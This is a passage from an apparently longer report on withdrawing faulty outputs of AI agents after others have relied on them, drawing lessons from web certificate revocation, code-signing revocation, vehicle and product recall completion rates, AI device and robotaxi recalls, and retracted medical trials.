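Few of these experiments test what happens when an operator finds a flaw after others have acted on it. When Sah and colleagues dropped a reply, and when Perera and colleagues made a machine or a booking fail, the agent saw an error immediately. In AgentRewind's tests, the mistakes were the agent's own, but a checking program reported a problem after each submission. SecondChance includes mistakes that nothing reveals, but it restarts the agent right after the mistake, before anyone has relied on it. Li and colleagues assume that something has already detected the harm.

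The closest match is Waghmare and Sufi's tests on files and databases, in which a colleague adds something before the repair begins. These tests are small and artificial, and the colleague's work doesn't depend on the agent's mistake. In a real case, a manager might rewrite a schedule based on an agent's cost figure that was too low. A three-way merge would then keep the new schedule even though it was based on the error. Trofimov and Novikov mention a tool, DART, that checks whether a rollback is still valid for programs that have already used the result. According to Zhuang and colleagues, DART needs a workflow with explicit steps and recovery points, which many agents don't have.

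There is also little evidence on how long an agent's errors stay fixable. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 runs step by step to see when an error became impossible to fix. In the nine cases where they could identify the exact moment, the error was impossible to fix as soon as the agent made it. Another 14 errors were still fixable when the run ended. But nobody else was using the records during those runs, and no refund deadline passed, so the 14 cases don't show how long a real booking or payment would stay reversible.

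## Measurements of certificate revocation on the web

The experiments on agents don't settle how outside parties respond to a revocation. There is far more evidence from the web, where browsers have had to handle revoked certificates for decades and the companies that issue the certificates mostly don't control the browsers.

When someone opens a shop's website, the browser must check that it has reached the shop and not an impostor. The shop's server sends a *certificate*, a file that links the site's name to a public key. The server uses the matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own. A *certificate authority*, such as Let's Encrypt or DigiCert, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site.

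Browsers treat a certificate as valid until its expiry date unless they learn otherwise. It may need to end sooner because a thief has copied the private key and can impersonate the site, because the certificate authority issued it by mistake, or because the site has closed. To revoke a certificate, the authority publishes a signed statement that nobody should rely on it. The certificate itself doesn't change, so a browser that never looks for the statement will keep accepting it.

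### Whether owners ask for revocation

Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, became public on April 7, 2014. It let attackers read parts of a server's memory, possibly including the private key, without leaving a trace. The owner of every affected server needed to install the corrected software, get a certificate with a new key, and revoke the old certificate.

In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues measured how many vulnerable certificates site owners replaced and revoked. They collected 628,692 valid certificates for the million most popular sites from 28 scans of the internet between October 2013 and April 2014. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had replaced about 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked less than 13%. Of the certificates replaced because of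 Heartbleed, 60% remained valid because owners hadn't revoked them. About 4% of the replacements used the old key, so a thief who had that key could still impersonate the site. After 16 weeks, 86% of the vulnerable certificates remained unrevoked.

The authorities had updated over 95% of their revocation lists within the previous day, so their publishing schedules were not the main cause of delay. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, which suggests that they depended on people to act. Some administrators told the researchers that they had seen no need to revoke because they had installed the fix quickly. But the flaw had already existed for two years, and someone could have stolen the key before the fix. A company that repairs a faulty agent could make the same mistake by assuming that the repair is enough and leaving the agent's earlier outputs in use.

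### Published lists and online checks

The oldest way to announce revocations is a *certificate revocation list* (CRL), which an authority signs and publishes at regular intervals. A browser can download the list and look for a certificate's serial number. For *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) took about 5 million valid certificates from 74 internet scans and downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months. Over 8% of unexpired certificates had been revoked, mostly because of Heartbleed. Even before Heartbleed, the share was above 1%.

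The lists were often too large to download while a user waited for a page. Half were under 900 bytes, but the small ones covered few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes, and the largest list was 76 megabytes. Lists also go out of date. Geoff Huston's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (APNIC, 2026) shows a Let's Encrypt list whose stated next update was nine days after its publication. A browser that kept its copy until then could accept a revoked certificate for up to nine days.

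The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) was meant to solve the size problem. The browser asks the authority about a single certificate and gets a short signed answer, usually under a kilobyte. This created three other problems:

- *Speed.* According to ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, a successful check typically took about 300 milliseconds. The average was nearly a second, because some checks took much longer.
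- *Privacy.* Each question tells the authority which site someone at a particular internet address is visiting. The questions also travel unencrypted, so others on the network can read them.
- *Availability.* Every visit to a site now depends on the authority's server as well as the site's own. By early 2025, Let's Encrypt was answering about 12 billion questions a day.

The answers weren't fully up to date either. *The Slow Death of OCSP* (Ristić, 2025) surveyed several popular authorities and found that their answers stayed valid for about seven days. Authorities prepared them in advance and let other servers store copies, which made the service faster and cheaper but delayed news of a revocation.

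### How an attacker defeats soft-fail

Browsers also had to do something when no answer came. Most chose to soft-fail, and an attacker who controls the user's connection can take advantage of this:

1. A thief copies a shop's private key. The shop finds out, and the authority revokes the certificate.
2. A customer joins a Wi-Fi network that the thief has set up in a café, and opens the shop's website.
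3. The thief's server replies with the revoked certificate and uses the stolen key to pass the browser's test.
4. The browser asks the authority whether the certificate is still good. The thief's network discards the question.
5. The browser gets no answer, soft-fails and opens the page. The customer enters a card number.

In *Revocation doesn't work* (ImperialViolet, 2011), Langley tested how browsers respond when revocation checks fail. He routed their traffic through a program that answered every check with an error. Internet Explorer 8 gave no sign of a problem, and Firefox only removed the mark it showed for certificates issued after stricter identity checks. Chrome displayed a small warning symbol that he expected many people to ignore.

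In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work against attackers who can intercept a site's traffic but can't block the certificate authority's answers. He had changed his mind by the time of ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), which goes through the cases according to the attacker's location.

| What the attacker controls | How the attacker gets past a soft-fail check |
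|---|---|
| The user's local network | Blocks the check |
| A country's internet connections | Blocks the check |
| Only the traffic to the site | Sends along an old answer from before the revocation, or gets new certificates by posing as the site's owner |

In the last case, the real owner can have the new certificates revoked, but the attacker can get more from another authority. Langley concluded that online checks slowed browsing without stopping attacks. In his 2012 post he compared a soft-fail check to a seat belt "that snaps when you crash", which may work 99% of the time, but only when nobody needs it. Chrome stopped checking most certificates online that year.

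Langley argued against the obvious alternative, which was to hard-fail. Connections to the authorities' servers sometimes fail by chance, so users would see more errors on sites that were working normally. Hotel Wi-Fi often requires a login on a secure page while blocking everything else, including the server that would confirm the page's certificate. If every browser hard-failed, an attacker could also take down large parts of the web by overloading one authority's servers. The authorities would have to pay for protection against this, and Langley doubted they could afford it.

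Liu and colleagues disagreed. They pointed out that authorities can spread copies of their answers across many servers, as large websites already do with their pages, so an outage at one would matter less. They also thought hard-failing would put useful pressure on unreliable authorities, because customers would complain. GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* defends even soft-fail, arguing that many attackers can't get into a position to block the check.

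Liu and colleagues built 244 test cases, with different kinds of certificates and failures, and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser made every check and rejected every certificate whose status it couldn't find out. Internet Explorer 11 came closest, because it refused a site when it couldn't get the status of the site's own certificate. So at least one major browser hard-failed in part, although the tests don't show how often its users lost access to legitimate sites. None of the mobile browsers in the tests checked for revocation at all.

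Langley's argument against soft-fail depends on an attacker being able to block the check. If an agent has miscopied account numbers, nobody is trying to hide the retraction. Suppose banks check 400 faulty payment orders against a retraction list that is unreachable 1% of the time. If the outages are unrelated to the fault, soft-fail will let about four orders through. An attacker who controls the connection could get all 400 through by blocking every check. Outages may also coincide with the fault by accident, for example if the operator shuts down the server that holds the list along with the agent. Soft-fail is therefore more useful for ordinary errors than for stolen keys, provided that the list stays online when the agent goes offline.

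Hard-fail is more practical where one organization runs both sides. Ristić suggests that OCSP could survive in such private networks, with strict checks. The gates tested on agents similarly refuse to act without recent revocation data. A company can accept its own agents stopping occasionally more easily than a browser maker can accept blocking other people's websites.

### Stapling and lists sent to browsers

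With *stapling*, the website's server, instead of the browser, regularly gets a signed status answer from the authority and sends it with the certificate. This removes most of the delay, and the authority no longer learns who visits the site. But an impostor's server can leave out the answer, and a browser that soft-fails will accept the certificate anyway.

Engineers added an optional mark called Must-Staple to close this gap. A browser that supports the mark rejects the certificate unless a recent answer comes with it, so a site can choose hard-fail for itself. An impostor can then reuse an old answer only until it expires, typically after a week. Ristić reports that Firefox supported the mark but other browsers did not, possibly because popular server software handled stapling badly. Few sites used stapling. In March 2015, Liu and colleagues found it on 2.6% of the servers they examined,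 but they connected to each server only once and so probably missed some that supported it.

Browser makers also tried sending revocations to browsers in advance. Google collects revocations from the authorities' lists, selects some, and sends them to Chrome in a file called a CRLSet. To hide a revocation from a user, an attacker must then block Chrome's updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of blocking one check during the attack.

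The CRLSet's weakness was that it covered few revocations. Google limited the file to 250 kilobytes. Of the 11.5 million revocations that Liu and colleagues found in the authorities' lists, only 41,105, or less than 0.4%, ever appeared in a CRLSet. For the 1,000 most popular sites, 41 of 392 revocations appeared. Of the revocations that did appear, Google added 60% within a day and over 90% within two days.

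Langley never presented CRLSets as complete. He had hoped to include only important revocations, such as those for stolen keys, and leave out routine replacements. That required authorities to give a reason for each revocation, but most revocations were published without one. An operator who publishes a list of retracted outputs could avoid this problem by recording how serious each error is, so that recipients with limited time know which errors to deal with first.

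ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) estimates what full coverage would have required. A quick search found 4.2 million revocations, which would take up 39 megabytes. Langley expected the number to double about twice in five years as more sites used encryption. He allowed for one more doubling because authorities would revoke more freely if browsers bore the cost:

4.2 million × 2 × 2 × 2 ≈ 34 million revocations, or about 300 megabytes

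Every user would have had to download this and keep it up to date, including on phones. Langley thought browser makers might do more good by spending the same resources on other protections.

Liu and colleagues proposed compressing the list of revoked certificates with a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses an item on the list but sometimes flags one that isn't. The browser would then need a second check only for flagged certificates. In 2017, several of the same researchers helped design CRLite, which builds on this idea and which Mozilla later adopted for Firefox. Because public logs record nearly all certificates, Mozilla can find the false alarms in advance and build the filter so that it gives the right answer for every certificate in the logs. Huston reports that this reduced 6.7 gigabytes of certificate data to a 1.3-megabyte filter. In 2025, Mozilla turned CRLite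 on for all desktop Firefox users.

An operator could use the same technique to distribute a long list of retracted outputs without revealing which outputs each recipient holds. The operator would need a complete record of everything the agent had issued, because the filter can wrongly flag an unrecorded output as retracted.

### Deadlines that authorities missed

The rules for certificate authorities set deadlines for revocation, usually 24 hours for the most serious problems and five days for others. Some authorities found that meeting the deadlines would break their customers' websites.

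In February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked whether a site's owner allowed it to issue certificates for that site. It announced that it would revoke about 3 million certificates within five days. By the deadline it had revoked about 1.7 million. It left the rest in place because many sites were still using them and visitors would have seen security warnings. Since its certificates lasted only 90 days, the remaining ones would soon expire.

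DigiCert faced a similar choice in July 2024. It had left out an underscore in one of its methods for checking that customers controlled their domains. The rules gave it 24 hours to revoke the roughly 83,000 affected certificates. Alegeus, a customer that provides payment software for health benefits, got a temporary restraining order from a federal court in Utah that barred DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates. DigiCert then gave some customers, including operators of critical infrastructure, several more days.

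In both cases, most of the certificates probably belonged to the right owners, so customers could see the disruption revocation would cause more easily than the harm it would prevent. An operator that withdraws thousands of an agent's outputs because a check was faulty, without knowing which ones are wrong, can expect the same resistance. Preparing replacements first would reduce that resistance, but it would also leave any wrong outputs in use for longer.

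In 2025, Mozilla and the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the common rules, introduced requirements for certificate authorities to have and test a plan for mass revocation. Such a plan covers, for example, how to contact customers and how to replace certificates quickly. Nothing comparable appears to exist for companies whose agents have sent faulty outputs to thousands of recipients.

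### Short lifetimes instead of revocation

Langley had suggested a different solution as early as 2011. If certificates lasted only a few days, an authority could end one by not renewing it, and browsers wouldn't need to check for revocation. Sites could keep using their current certificates through a short outage at the authority, but an outage lasting several days would still be a problem.

The industry has moved toward revocation lists and short-lived certificates. In August 2023, the CA/Browser Forum voted to make OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory, and to allow short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt stopped including OCSP details in its certificates in May 2025 and later shut down its OCSP servers. Google's *How long is revocation status data available using CRLs or OCSP?*, updated in April 2026, confirms that its certificate authority is phasing out OCSP for most certificates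 and keeping lists. Let's Encrypt is also cutting its standard certificate lifetime from 90 to 45 days in stages, starting in May 2026, and offers certificates that last about six days on request.

Suppose a thief steals a key at a random point in a certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate. On average, half of its lifetime remains:

| Lifetime | Average time left after the theft | Longest possible time left |
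|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| 45 days | 22.5 days | 45 days |
| 6 days | 3 days | 6 days |

Huston, writing for APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, thinks these changes achieve little. Attackers now do their damage within minutes or hours, so he regards 45 days as practically the same as 90, and even seven days as too long. He also tested revocation in April 2026 by getting a certificate from Let's Encrypt, revoking it the same day and confirming that it was on the published list. Firefox, Chrome and Safari still accepted it 48 hours later.

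Let's Encrypt reasonably argues that shorter certificate lifetimes limit the harm from a stolen key and make revocation more efficient, since revocation lists can leave out expired certificates. Shorter lifetimes are most useful when nobody responds to a theft, which was the usual outcome after Heartbleed. Some vulnerable certificates that owners had replaced but never revoked were valid for up to five more years. A 45-day lifetime would have ended that risk within weeks, but it would not have helped anyone attacked on the first day.

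Huston attributes his test result to browsers keeping only selected revocations. This fits Chrome, but Firefox uses CRLite, which aims to cover every revocation. CRLite's filter may not yet have included the certificate, which was only a few hours old when he revoked it, or his copy of Firefox may not have received the latest update. The test shows that a revocation on the public list can still go unnoticed two days later, but a single certificate isn't enough to tell how often Firefox misses one.

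Huston also writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has adopted Langley's idea of certificates that last only a few days, but this was out of date. Ristić had reported Let's Encrypt's plans for six-day certificates in January 2025, and Let's Encrypt made them generally available a year later. They are still optional, and most sites use longer ones.

Expiry could also limit reliance on some of an agent's outputs. For example, a supplier's agent could mark each price quote as valid for three days, so a wrong quote would lapse even if the customer never received a retraction. This works for outputs that people can easily renew. It's less suitable for a medical summary or a contract, which readers may need for years, and it doesn't help with a payment, because the recipient already has the money.

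### Signed programs and the choice of date

Revoking a website's certificate, or letting it expire, stops browsers from making new connections under it. Neither helps a customer who has already given a card number to an impostor, or reverses the thief's purchases. Measurements of web certificates are therefore evidence about how relying parties learn to stop trusting a certificate, but not about how to repair harm done before they stop.

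Certificates for software are a closer parallel to an agent's outputs. A publisher uses a *code-signing certificate* to sign a program, and Windows checks the signature before running it. People may use the program for years, so a trusted service can add a timestamp showing when the publisher signed it. Windows then accepts the signature even after the certificate expires, as long as the publisher signed the program before that date.

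If someone has used the certificate to sign malware, the authority must decide how far back the revocation should reach. It sets an effective date. Programs with a timestamp before that date stay trusted, and later ones don't. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *The Broken Shield*, call it a *hard revocation* if the date is when the certificate was issued, which withdraws trust from every program signed with it, including the harmless ones. A *soft revocation* uses a later date, in order to keep programs that the publisher signed before the problem began. (These terms have nothing to do with hard-fail and soft-fail.)

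An operator withdrawing an agent's reports has to make the same choice. In an invented example, an agent writes ten reports a day from March 1 to June 30, and a fault makes every report from May 11 onward wrong.

| Operator withdraws reports from | Reports withdrawn | Sound reports lost | Wrong reports still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 (hard) | 1,220 | 710 | 0 |
| May 11 (soft, correct date) | 510 | 0 | 0 |
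| June 1 (soft, too late) | 300 | 0 | 210 |

Kim and colleagues collected 145,582 code-signing certificates and found that authorities had revoked 5,410 of them, 83% with soft revocations. To check the revocation dates, they examined a separate group of 891 soft revocations for which they knew when some of the programs had been signed. In 45 cases the authority had set the date too late, by as much as 1,019 days, which left 250 malicious programs trusted. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers could check only the programs in their data. Kotzias, Matic and colleagues (2015) had earlier noticed that malware could stay trusted in this way and proposed hard revocations as a remedy.

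Authorities were also slow to revoke certificates used to sign malware. Industry rules required them to do so within seven days of learning about the misuse, unless the certificate's owner gave a good reason for delay. Kim and colleagues tracked when certificates appeared on the revocation lists between April and September 2017, and compared these dates with the first sighting of malware signed with the same certificate. The median delay was 38 days, but a few cases took years, which raised the mean to 171 days. Some of this delay may not have been the authorities' fault, because they may not have heard about the malware immediately. The figures leave out certificates that were still unrevoked when the study ended.

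To estimate how many such certificates existed, Kim and colleagues borrowed a method that biologists use to count animals. They compared two collections of malware and counted the certificates that appeared in both:

estimated total = (number in first × number in second) / number in both

By this estimate, the two collections together contained only about 36.5% of the certificates that criminals were using. An operator could use the same method to estimate how many faulty outputs a search has missed. If one team finds 60, another finds 50, and 40 are the same, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75. The teams have found 70 between them, so about five are probably still missing. This assumes that the teams work independently and that every faulty output is equally easy to find. If both teams tend to find the obvious errors, more than five will be missing.

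Windows soft-fails when it can't get a program's revocation status. Langley thought this check was still worthwhile, unlike the equivalent check for websites, because someone who emails a malicious program to a victim usually has no control over the victim's network and so can't block the check. An agent that emails a report usually has no control over the recipient's network either, so a soft-fail check by the recipient would catch most retracted reports.

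Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, examined 3.2 million signed malicious files and found that authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign them. In 315 cases, malware avoided revocation checks because criminals had obtained several certificates under the same or slightly altered names, so revoking one didn't stop them. Similarly, an operator who retracts a faulty report may miss copies that other agents have reissued under new titles.

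Revocations of signed programs also have to remain available indefinitely, because the programs themselves do. Kim and colleagues found 278 certificates that authorities had put on their revocation lists and later removed. One authority explained that its system had been deleting revocations when the certificates expired, and it fixed this. Thirteen lists were never reachable during the study. The internet address of one was for sale after a reseller closed that part of its business, so a buyer could have taken over the list. Zhao and colleagues describe how an authority can lose the ability to revoke certificates when the credentials it needs to sign its revocation lists become invalid. An agent's reports may also outlast the company that ran the agent, so another organization would need the records and the authority to keep the retractions available.

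## Statistics on product recalls and retracted research

Many people who rely on an agent's work will learn of a retraction by letter or email, and no software will make them act on it. Product recalls show how people respond to such notices, because US regulators have for years counted how many recalled items get fixed. Retracted research papers are more like an agent's reports, since the faulty item is information, which nobody can take back.

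### How a recall works

The details differ between products, but most recalls go through the same steps:

1. *Finding the defect.* A manufacturer or a regulator decides that a product is unsafe or breaks a safety standard. In the US, a car maker must then report the affected vehicles and its plan for a free remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).
2. *Tracing.* The manufacturer works out which units have the defect, usually from lot or serial numbers. Each car has its own identification number, so a maker can match a bad batch of parts to particular cars. A lot number on a packet of food identifies the batch but not the buyer.
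3. *Notice.* Car makers must write to owners by first-class mail within 60 days of their report. If no remedy is ready, they send an interim letter and write again when it is.
4. *Remedy.* The company repairs or replaces the product, or refunds the price.
5. *Effectiveness checks.* For food, drugs and medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects the company to confirm that the businesses and people it notified got the message and acted on it. Depending on the danger, the company may check all of them, 10%, 2% or none.
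6. *Closure.* The FDA ends a recall when it decides that the company has made all reasonable efforts, so some faulty units may remain in use. Vehicle recalls never expire, as NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* points out, although makers stop reporting on them after about five years.

An agent's operator could easily copy the effectiveness check. After emailing a retraction to 1,000 customers, staff could phone 50 of them and ask what they had done in response. Without such a check, the operator would know only how many emails it had sent.

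### How many recalled items get fixed

NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) gives the agency's formula:

completion rate = vehicles remedied / (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

Vehicles that a dealer inspected and found not to need a repair count as remedied. NHTSA usually takes the figure from the fifth quarterly report, a little over a year after the remedy becomes available. The agency can't verify the manufacturers' counts, including the number of vehicles they subtract.

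NHTSA's *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 73.4% for recalls begun in 2024, up from 67.0% for those begun in 2023. Such averages depend on how much weight large recalls get. If a maker fixes all of 700 vehicles in one recall and 86% of 3,000 in another, the plain average of the two rates is 93%, but only 89% of the vehicles are fixed. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports a rate weighted by recall size of 65.8% for recalls begun between 2012 and 2022.

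Most repairs happen early. In 2025 Toyota recalled 1,716 vehicles because the driver's airbag might not inflate. Quarterly counts published by NHTSA (2026) show 660 repairs in the first report, then 444, 141, 60, 54 and 30 in the next five. By then Toyota had repaired 1,389 vehicles and classed 135 as unreachable. The completion rate is 88% without the unreachable vehicles and 81% with them. An operator reporting on a retraction would face the same choice, and leaving out outputs whose recipients it couldn't find would raise its success rate even if it made no more corrections.

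Recalls of consumer products are much less effective once people have taken the products home. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees goods such as toys and appliances, analyzed 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. Its *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% across goods held by manufacturers, distributors, shops and consumers, but about 6% for goods already with consumers. Most of the corrected goods had therefore probably never been sold. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024) similarly estimates that people return or discard 6–10% of recalled products, but it gives no source.

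| Recalled goods | Share remedied |
|---|---|
| Light vehicles, oldest up to 3 years old | 84.1% |
| Light vehicles, oldest 4 to 9 years old | 62.6% |
| Light vehicles, oldest 10 years or more | 34.2% |
| Consumer products, shops and homes together | 65% |
| Consumer products in homes | About 6% |

The vehicle figures come from NHTSA and cover recalls begun between 2018 and 2022. They group recalls by the oldest vehicle in each, because manufacturers don't report repairs by model year. A recall in the over-ten-years group can therefore include much newer cars, so the true rate for cars over ten years old may be lower than 34.2%.

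More recent figures for consumer products are patchy. Kids In Danger, a nonprofit, looked at children's products recalled in 2022 and found that 22% of the items had been returned, repaired or destroyed, WHIO-TV reported. However, only 34 of the group's 96 requests for CPSC records produced enough data, according to its *Recall Reality Report* (2024). Companies don't always supply the data. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined recalls closed between February 2016 and May 2020 and found that only 61% of the firms had submitted their required monthly reports more than three-quarters of the time.

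The FDA's public database of medical device recalls lists how many units were on the market and whether each recall is open, completed or terminated, but it gives no completion percentage. Such a percentage would be hard to interpret for implants, because surgery to remove one may be more dangerous than the fault. Doctors may reasonably respond to a recall notice by leaving the faulty device in place and monitoring the patient.

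### Why notices fail

Vehicles have higher recall completion rates than most other products, largely because states register their owners. NHTSA gives the lack of state registration as the main reason completion rates are lower for tires, child seats and other equipment. But vehicle registration records go out of date. In older recalls, up to 30% of unrepaired vehicles change owner or address every year. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not have been getting its letters. When canvassers in a pilot program visited owners at home, they found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

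New cars are easier to reach because they go back to the dealer for servicing and warranty repairs. The dealer also has the first buyer's contact details and hopes to sell that person another car. A third owner who uses an independent garage has no such connection to a dealer.

Owners who get the recall letter may misunderstand or distrust it. In interviews about Takata airbags, which can explode and spray metal fragments, many owners thought the airbag might simply fail to inflate. Others took the letter for a sales pitch or a scam. About 40% of owners in a 2018 survey gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair. The repair is free, but the owner may have to take time off work and do without the car.

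Completion rates are also lower when the remedy comes late. NHTSA found a rate of roughly 67% when makers told owners within 60 days that a repair was available, and roughly 45% when it took a year. Part of that gap may reflect other differences, since recalls that need new parts for old cars are both slow and hard to complete. But owners whose first letter offers no repair may also be less attentive to the next one. An operator who has found a faulty report should still warn readers before the corrected version is ready, because they can stop using the report right away. If readers have to do something more, such as rerun their own figures, the operator should make the second message stand out from the first.

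These figures separate two of the steps in the invented payment example, whether a notice arrives and whether the recipient acts on it. A low completion rate alone doesn't show which step failed, and it can make a notice look less effective than it was. CPSC says that some people keep a recalled product but use it more carefully, and concludes that the correction rate probably understates how well notices work. Counting replies to an agent's retraction would similarly miss a customer who read it, saw that the error didn't matter and never replied.

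### Takata airbags

The recall of airbags made by Takata, a Japanese supplier, is the largest in US automotive history. The airbags' inflators use a chemical propellant to fill the bag in a crash. Heat and humidity degrade the propellant over the years, and it can then burn too violently and burst the inflator's metal case. NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* of February 2026 attributes 28 deaths and at least 400 reported injuries in the US to the defect.

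The recall started slowly. By November 2014, nine car makers had fixed about 6% of the nearly 8 million vehicles they had recalled in the previous two years (Insurance Journal, 2014). Replacement parts were scarce, so in November 2015 NHTSA began directing them to the most dangerous vehicles first, mainly older cars in hot and humid places. According to NHTSA, twelve manufacturers had until the end of 2017 to repair every vehicle in the three highest-priority groups, but none met that deadline.

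Meanwhile, the number of recalled inflators kept growing as Takata and the car makers added models to the list:

| Date | Inflators under recall in the US |
|---|---|
| 2018 | About 50 million |
| 2019 | About 56 million |
| 2020 | About 61 million |
| January 2021 | About 67 million |

By January 2021, car makers had repaired or otherwise accounted for about 50 million of the 67 million recalled Takata air bag inflators, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). That was as many as were under recall in 2018, but the recall had since grown, so about 17 million were still outstanding. An AI agent's operator can end up in the same position if staff repair the faulty outputs on their list while investigators keep finding more.

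In November 2026, Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.6 million more vehicles with Takata airbag inflators. These inflators contain a drying agent that was supposed to protect the propellant, and all the US deaths involved inflators without one. No inflator in this group is known to have burst, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). The companies acted on signs of degradation and simulations. Earlier recalls included some inflators with the drying agent, in Volkswagen and Ford vehicles among others, but far more without it.

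A current official total of unrepaired vehicles is hard to find. Dealership Guy's *Nearly 5 million vehicles need Takata airbags replaced* cites data from CARFAX, a company that sells vehicle histories, showing more than 4.8 million unrepaired vehicles still on the road in 2026. The figure was 6 million two years earlier and fell partly because owners scrapped old cars. FCA, which makes Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram vehicles, told NHTSA in February 2026 that about 225,000 of its vehicles remained unrepaired after it replaced more than 6.6 million inflators. FCA told the owners of the unrepaired vehicles not to drive them.

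Do-not-drive warnings can raise repair rates. In January 2018, owners had brought in only 6% of a group of 2006 Ford Rangers with an especially dangerous defect. Ford then told owners not to drive the trucks, and by October the repair rate was 82%, according to NHTSA. The increase can't be attributed to the warning alone, because regulators and manufacturers were also running publicity campaigns and offering repairs at people's homes.

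During the recall, manufacturers also tested other ways of reaching owners. Letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times those from the manufacturers' own notices. A toll road operator in Virginia emailed about 37,000 account holders, and completion rates were eight to ten times those of other methods. At one vehicle auction, where nobody had to find the car or inconvenience a driver, mechanics fixed about 90% of the cars with open recalls. These comparisons are rough because NHTSA mostly gives multiples without the underlying rates, so even a tenfold increase may leave the rate low. Still, they suggest that a retraction should come through someone the recipient already deals with. For example, a notice about a wrong payment might get more attention in the customer's banking app than from a company the customer had never heard of.

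Australia temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags and reached a completion rate of 99.9%. This works like a hard-fail check, since the owner can't legally keep using the car until it is fixed. The US has no such national rule. In December 2026 Eric Green, who runs a compensation fund for Takata victims, asked every state and territory to require the repair before renewing a registration or recording a change of owner. EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) named no state that had agreed. Few of an agent's outputs have to pass through an official checkpoint, but some do. A tax office could reject a return based on a retracted statement, and a company's own payment system could refuse an invoice that an agent approved by mistake.

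### Recalls of AI products

A recall's completion rate measures the share of units that have been remedied and doesn't account for harm they had already done. Replacing every Takata inflator would bring the rate to 100% without undoing the 28 deaths. For most products, this limitation hardly affects how people interpret the rate, because a recall is meant to prevent further injuries. With AI products, the harm is often a wrong decision that people still rely on, so the gap between fixing the product and fixing its effects is much wider.

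*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) covers 950 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of these devices accounted for 182 recalls. The most common cause was diagnostic or measurement error (109 recalls), and about 43% of all recalls came within a year of authorization. Some recalls concerned physical hazards, so the AI was not always at fault. The study did not measure how many patients had received a wrong result.

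Suppose an AI system that reads chest scans misses small tumors for three months. The manufacturer completes the recall overnight by sending corrected software to every hospital, but patients with missed tumors still have a clean report in their files. To help them, each hospital would have to list the scans the faulty version processed, read them again and call back the patients whose results changed. It can do this only if it recorded which version read each scan.

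Robotaxis provide the clearest examples of quick software recalls. NHTSA lists Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, among the companies that recalled self-driving systems between 2022 and 2025. On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix mispredicted how a pickup truck being towed at an odd angle would move, and hit it. A second Waymo car hit the same truck a few minutes later. Waymo began sending out a software fix on December 20 and had updated its whole fleet by January 12. It filed the recall, covering 444 vehicles, in February.

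Waymo had therefore completed the recall before it officially began. No car owner managed anything similar in the Takata case. Waymo could do it because it owned every affected vehicle and could update them all remotely. An agent's operator has the same control over its own software. The two collisions also show how quickly a shared fault can recur, since every car in the fleet ran the same program and would probably have made the same mistake.

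An installed update may also fail to fix the fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo had already updated the vehicles by then, but in November the school district in Austin, Texas, had reported that Waymo's cars were still passing stopped buses after earlier updates meant to prevent it. A completion rate would have counted those cars as remedied as soon as they had the new software. An operator who corrects an agent should therefore test whether the fault still occurs, as well as confirm that the new version is running.

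None of these updates changed past journeys. This matters little for Waymo, because most robotaxi journeys leave nothing to correct once the passengers get out. It matters more for an agent that keeps accounts, because each wrong entry stays in use until someone finds it.

### Retracted research

When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice and marks its own copy, but people who have already downloaded, cited or relied on the paper have to find out for themselves. The paper may also have become part of other work. In medicine, researchers combine the results of several trials in a *meta-analysis*, usually as part of a systematic review of everything known on a question. Committees then use these reviews to write guidelines for doctors. A faulty trial can therefore influence treatment through reviews and guidelines in which its title appears only in a reference list.

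In the VITALITY study, published in the BMJ, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured this chain. They began with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included the trials' results. These reviews contained 3,902 meta-analyses that the researchers could recalculate. They removed the retracted trials and compared the new results with the old.

| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
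|---|---|
| The result gained or lost statistical significance | 16.0% |
| The direction of the effect reversed | 8.4% |
| Both | 3.9% |
| The size of the effect changed by more than half | 15.7% |

About a fifth of the results changed in direction, significance or both. Meta-analyses of only a few trials were the most likely to change, because each trial counted for more. The researchers also found 157 guideline documents that used evidence from 68 reviews whose conclusions the retracted trials had distorted.

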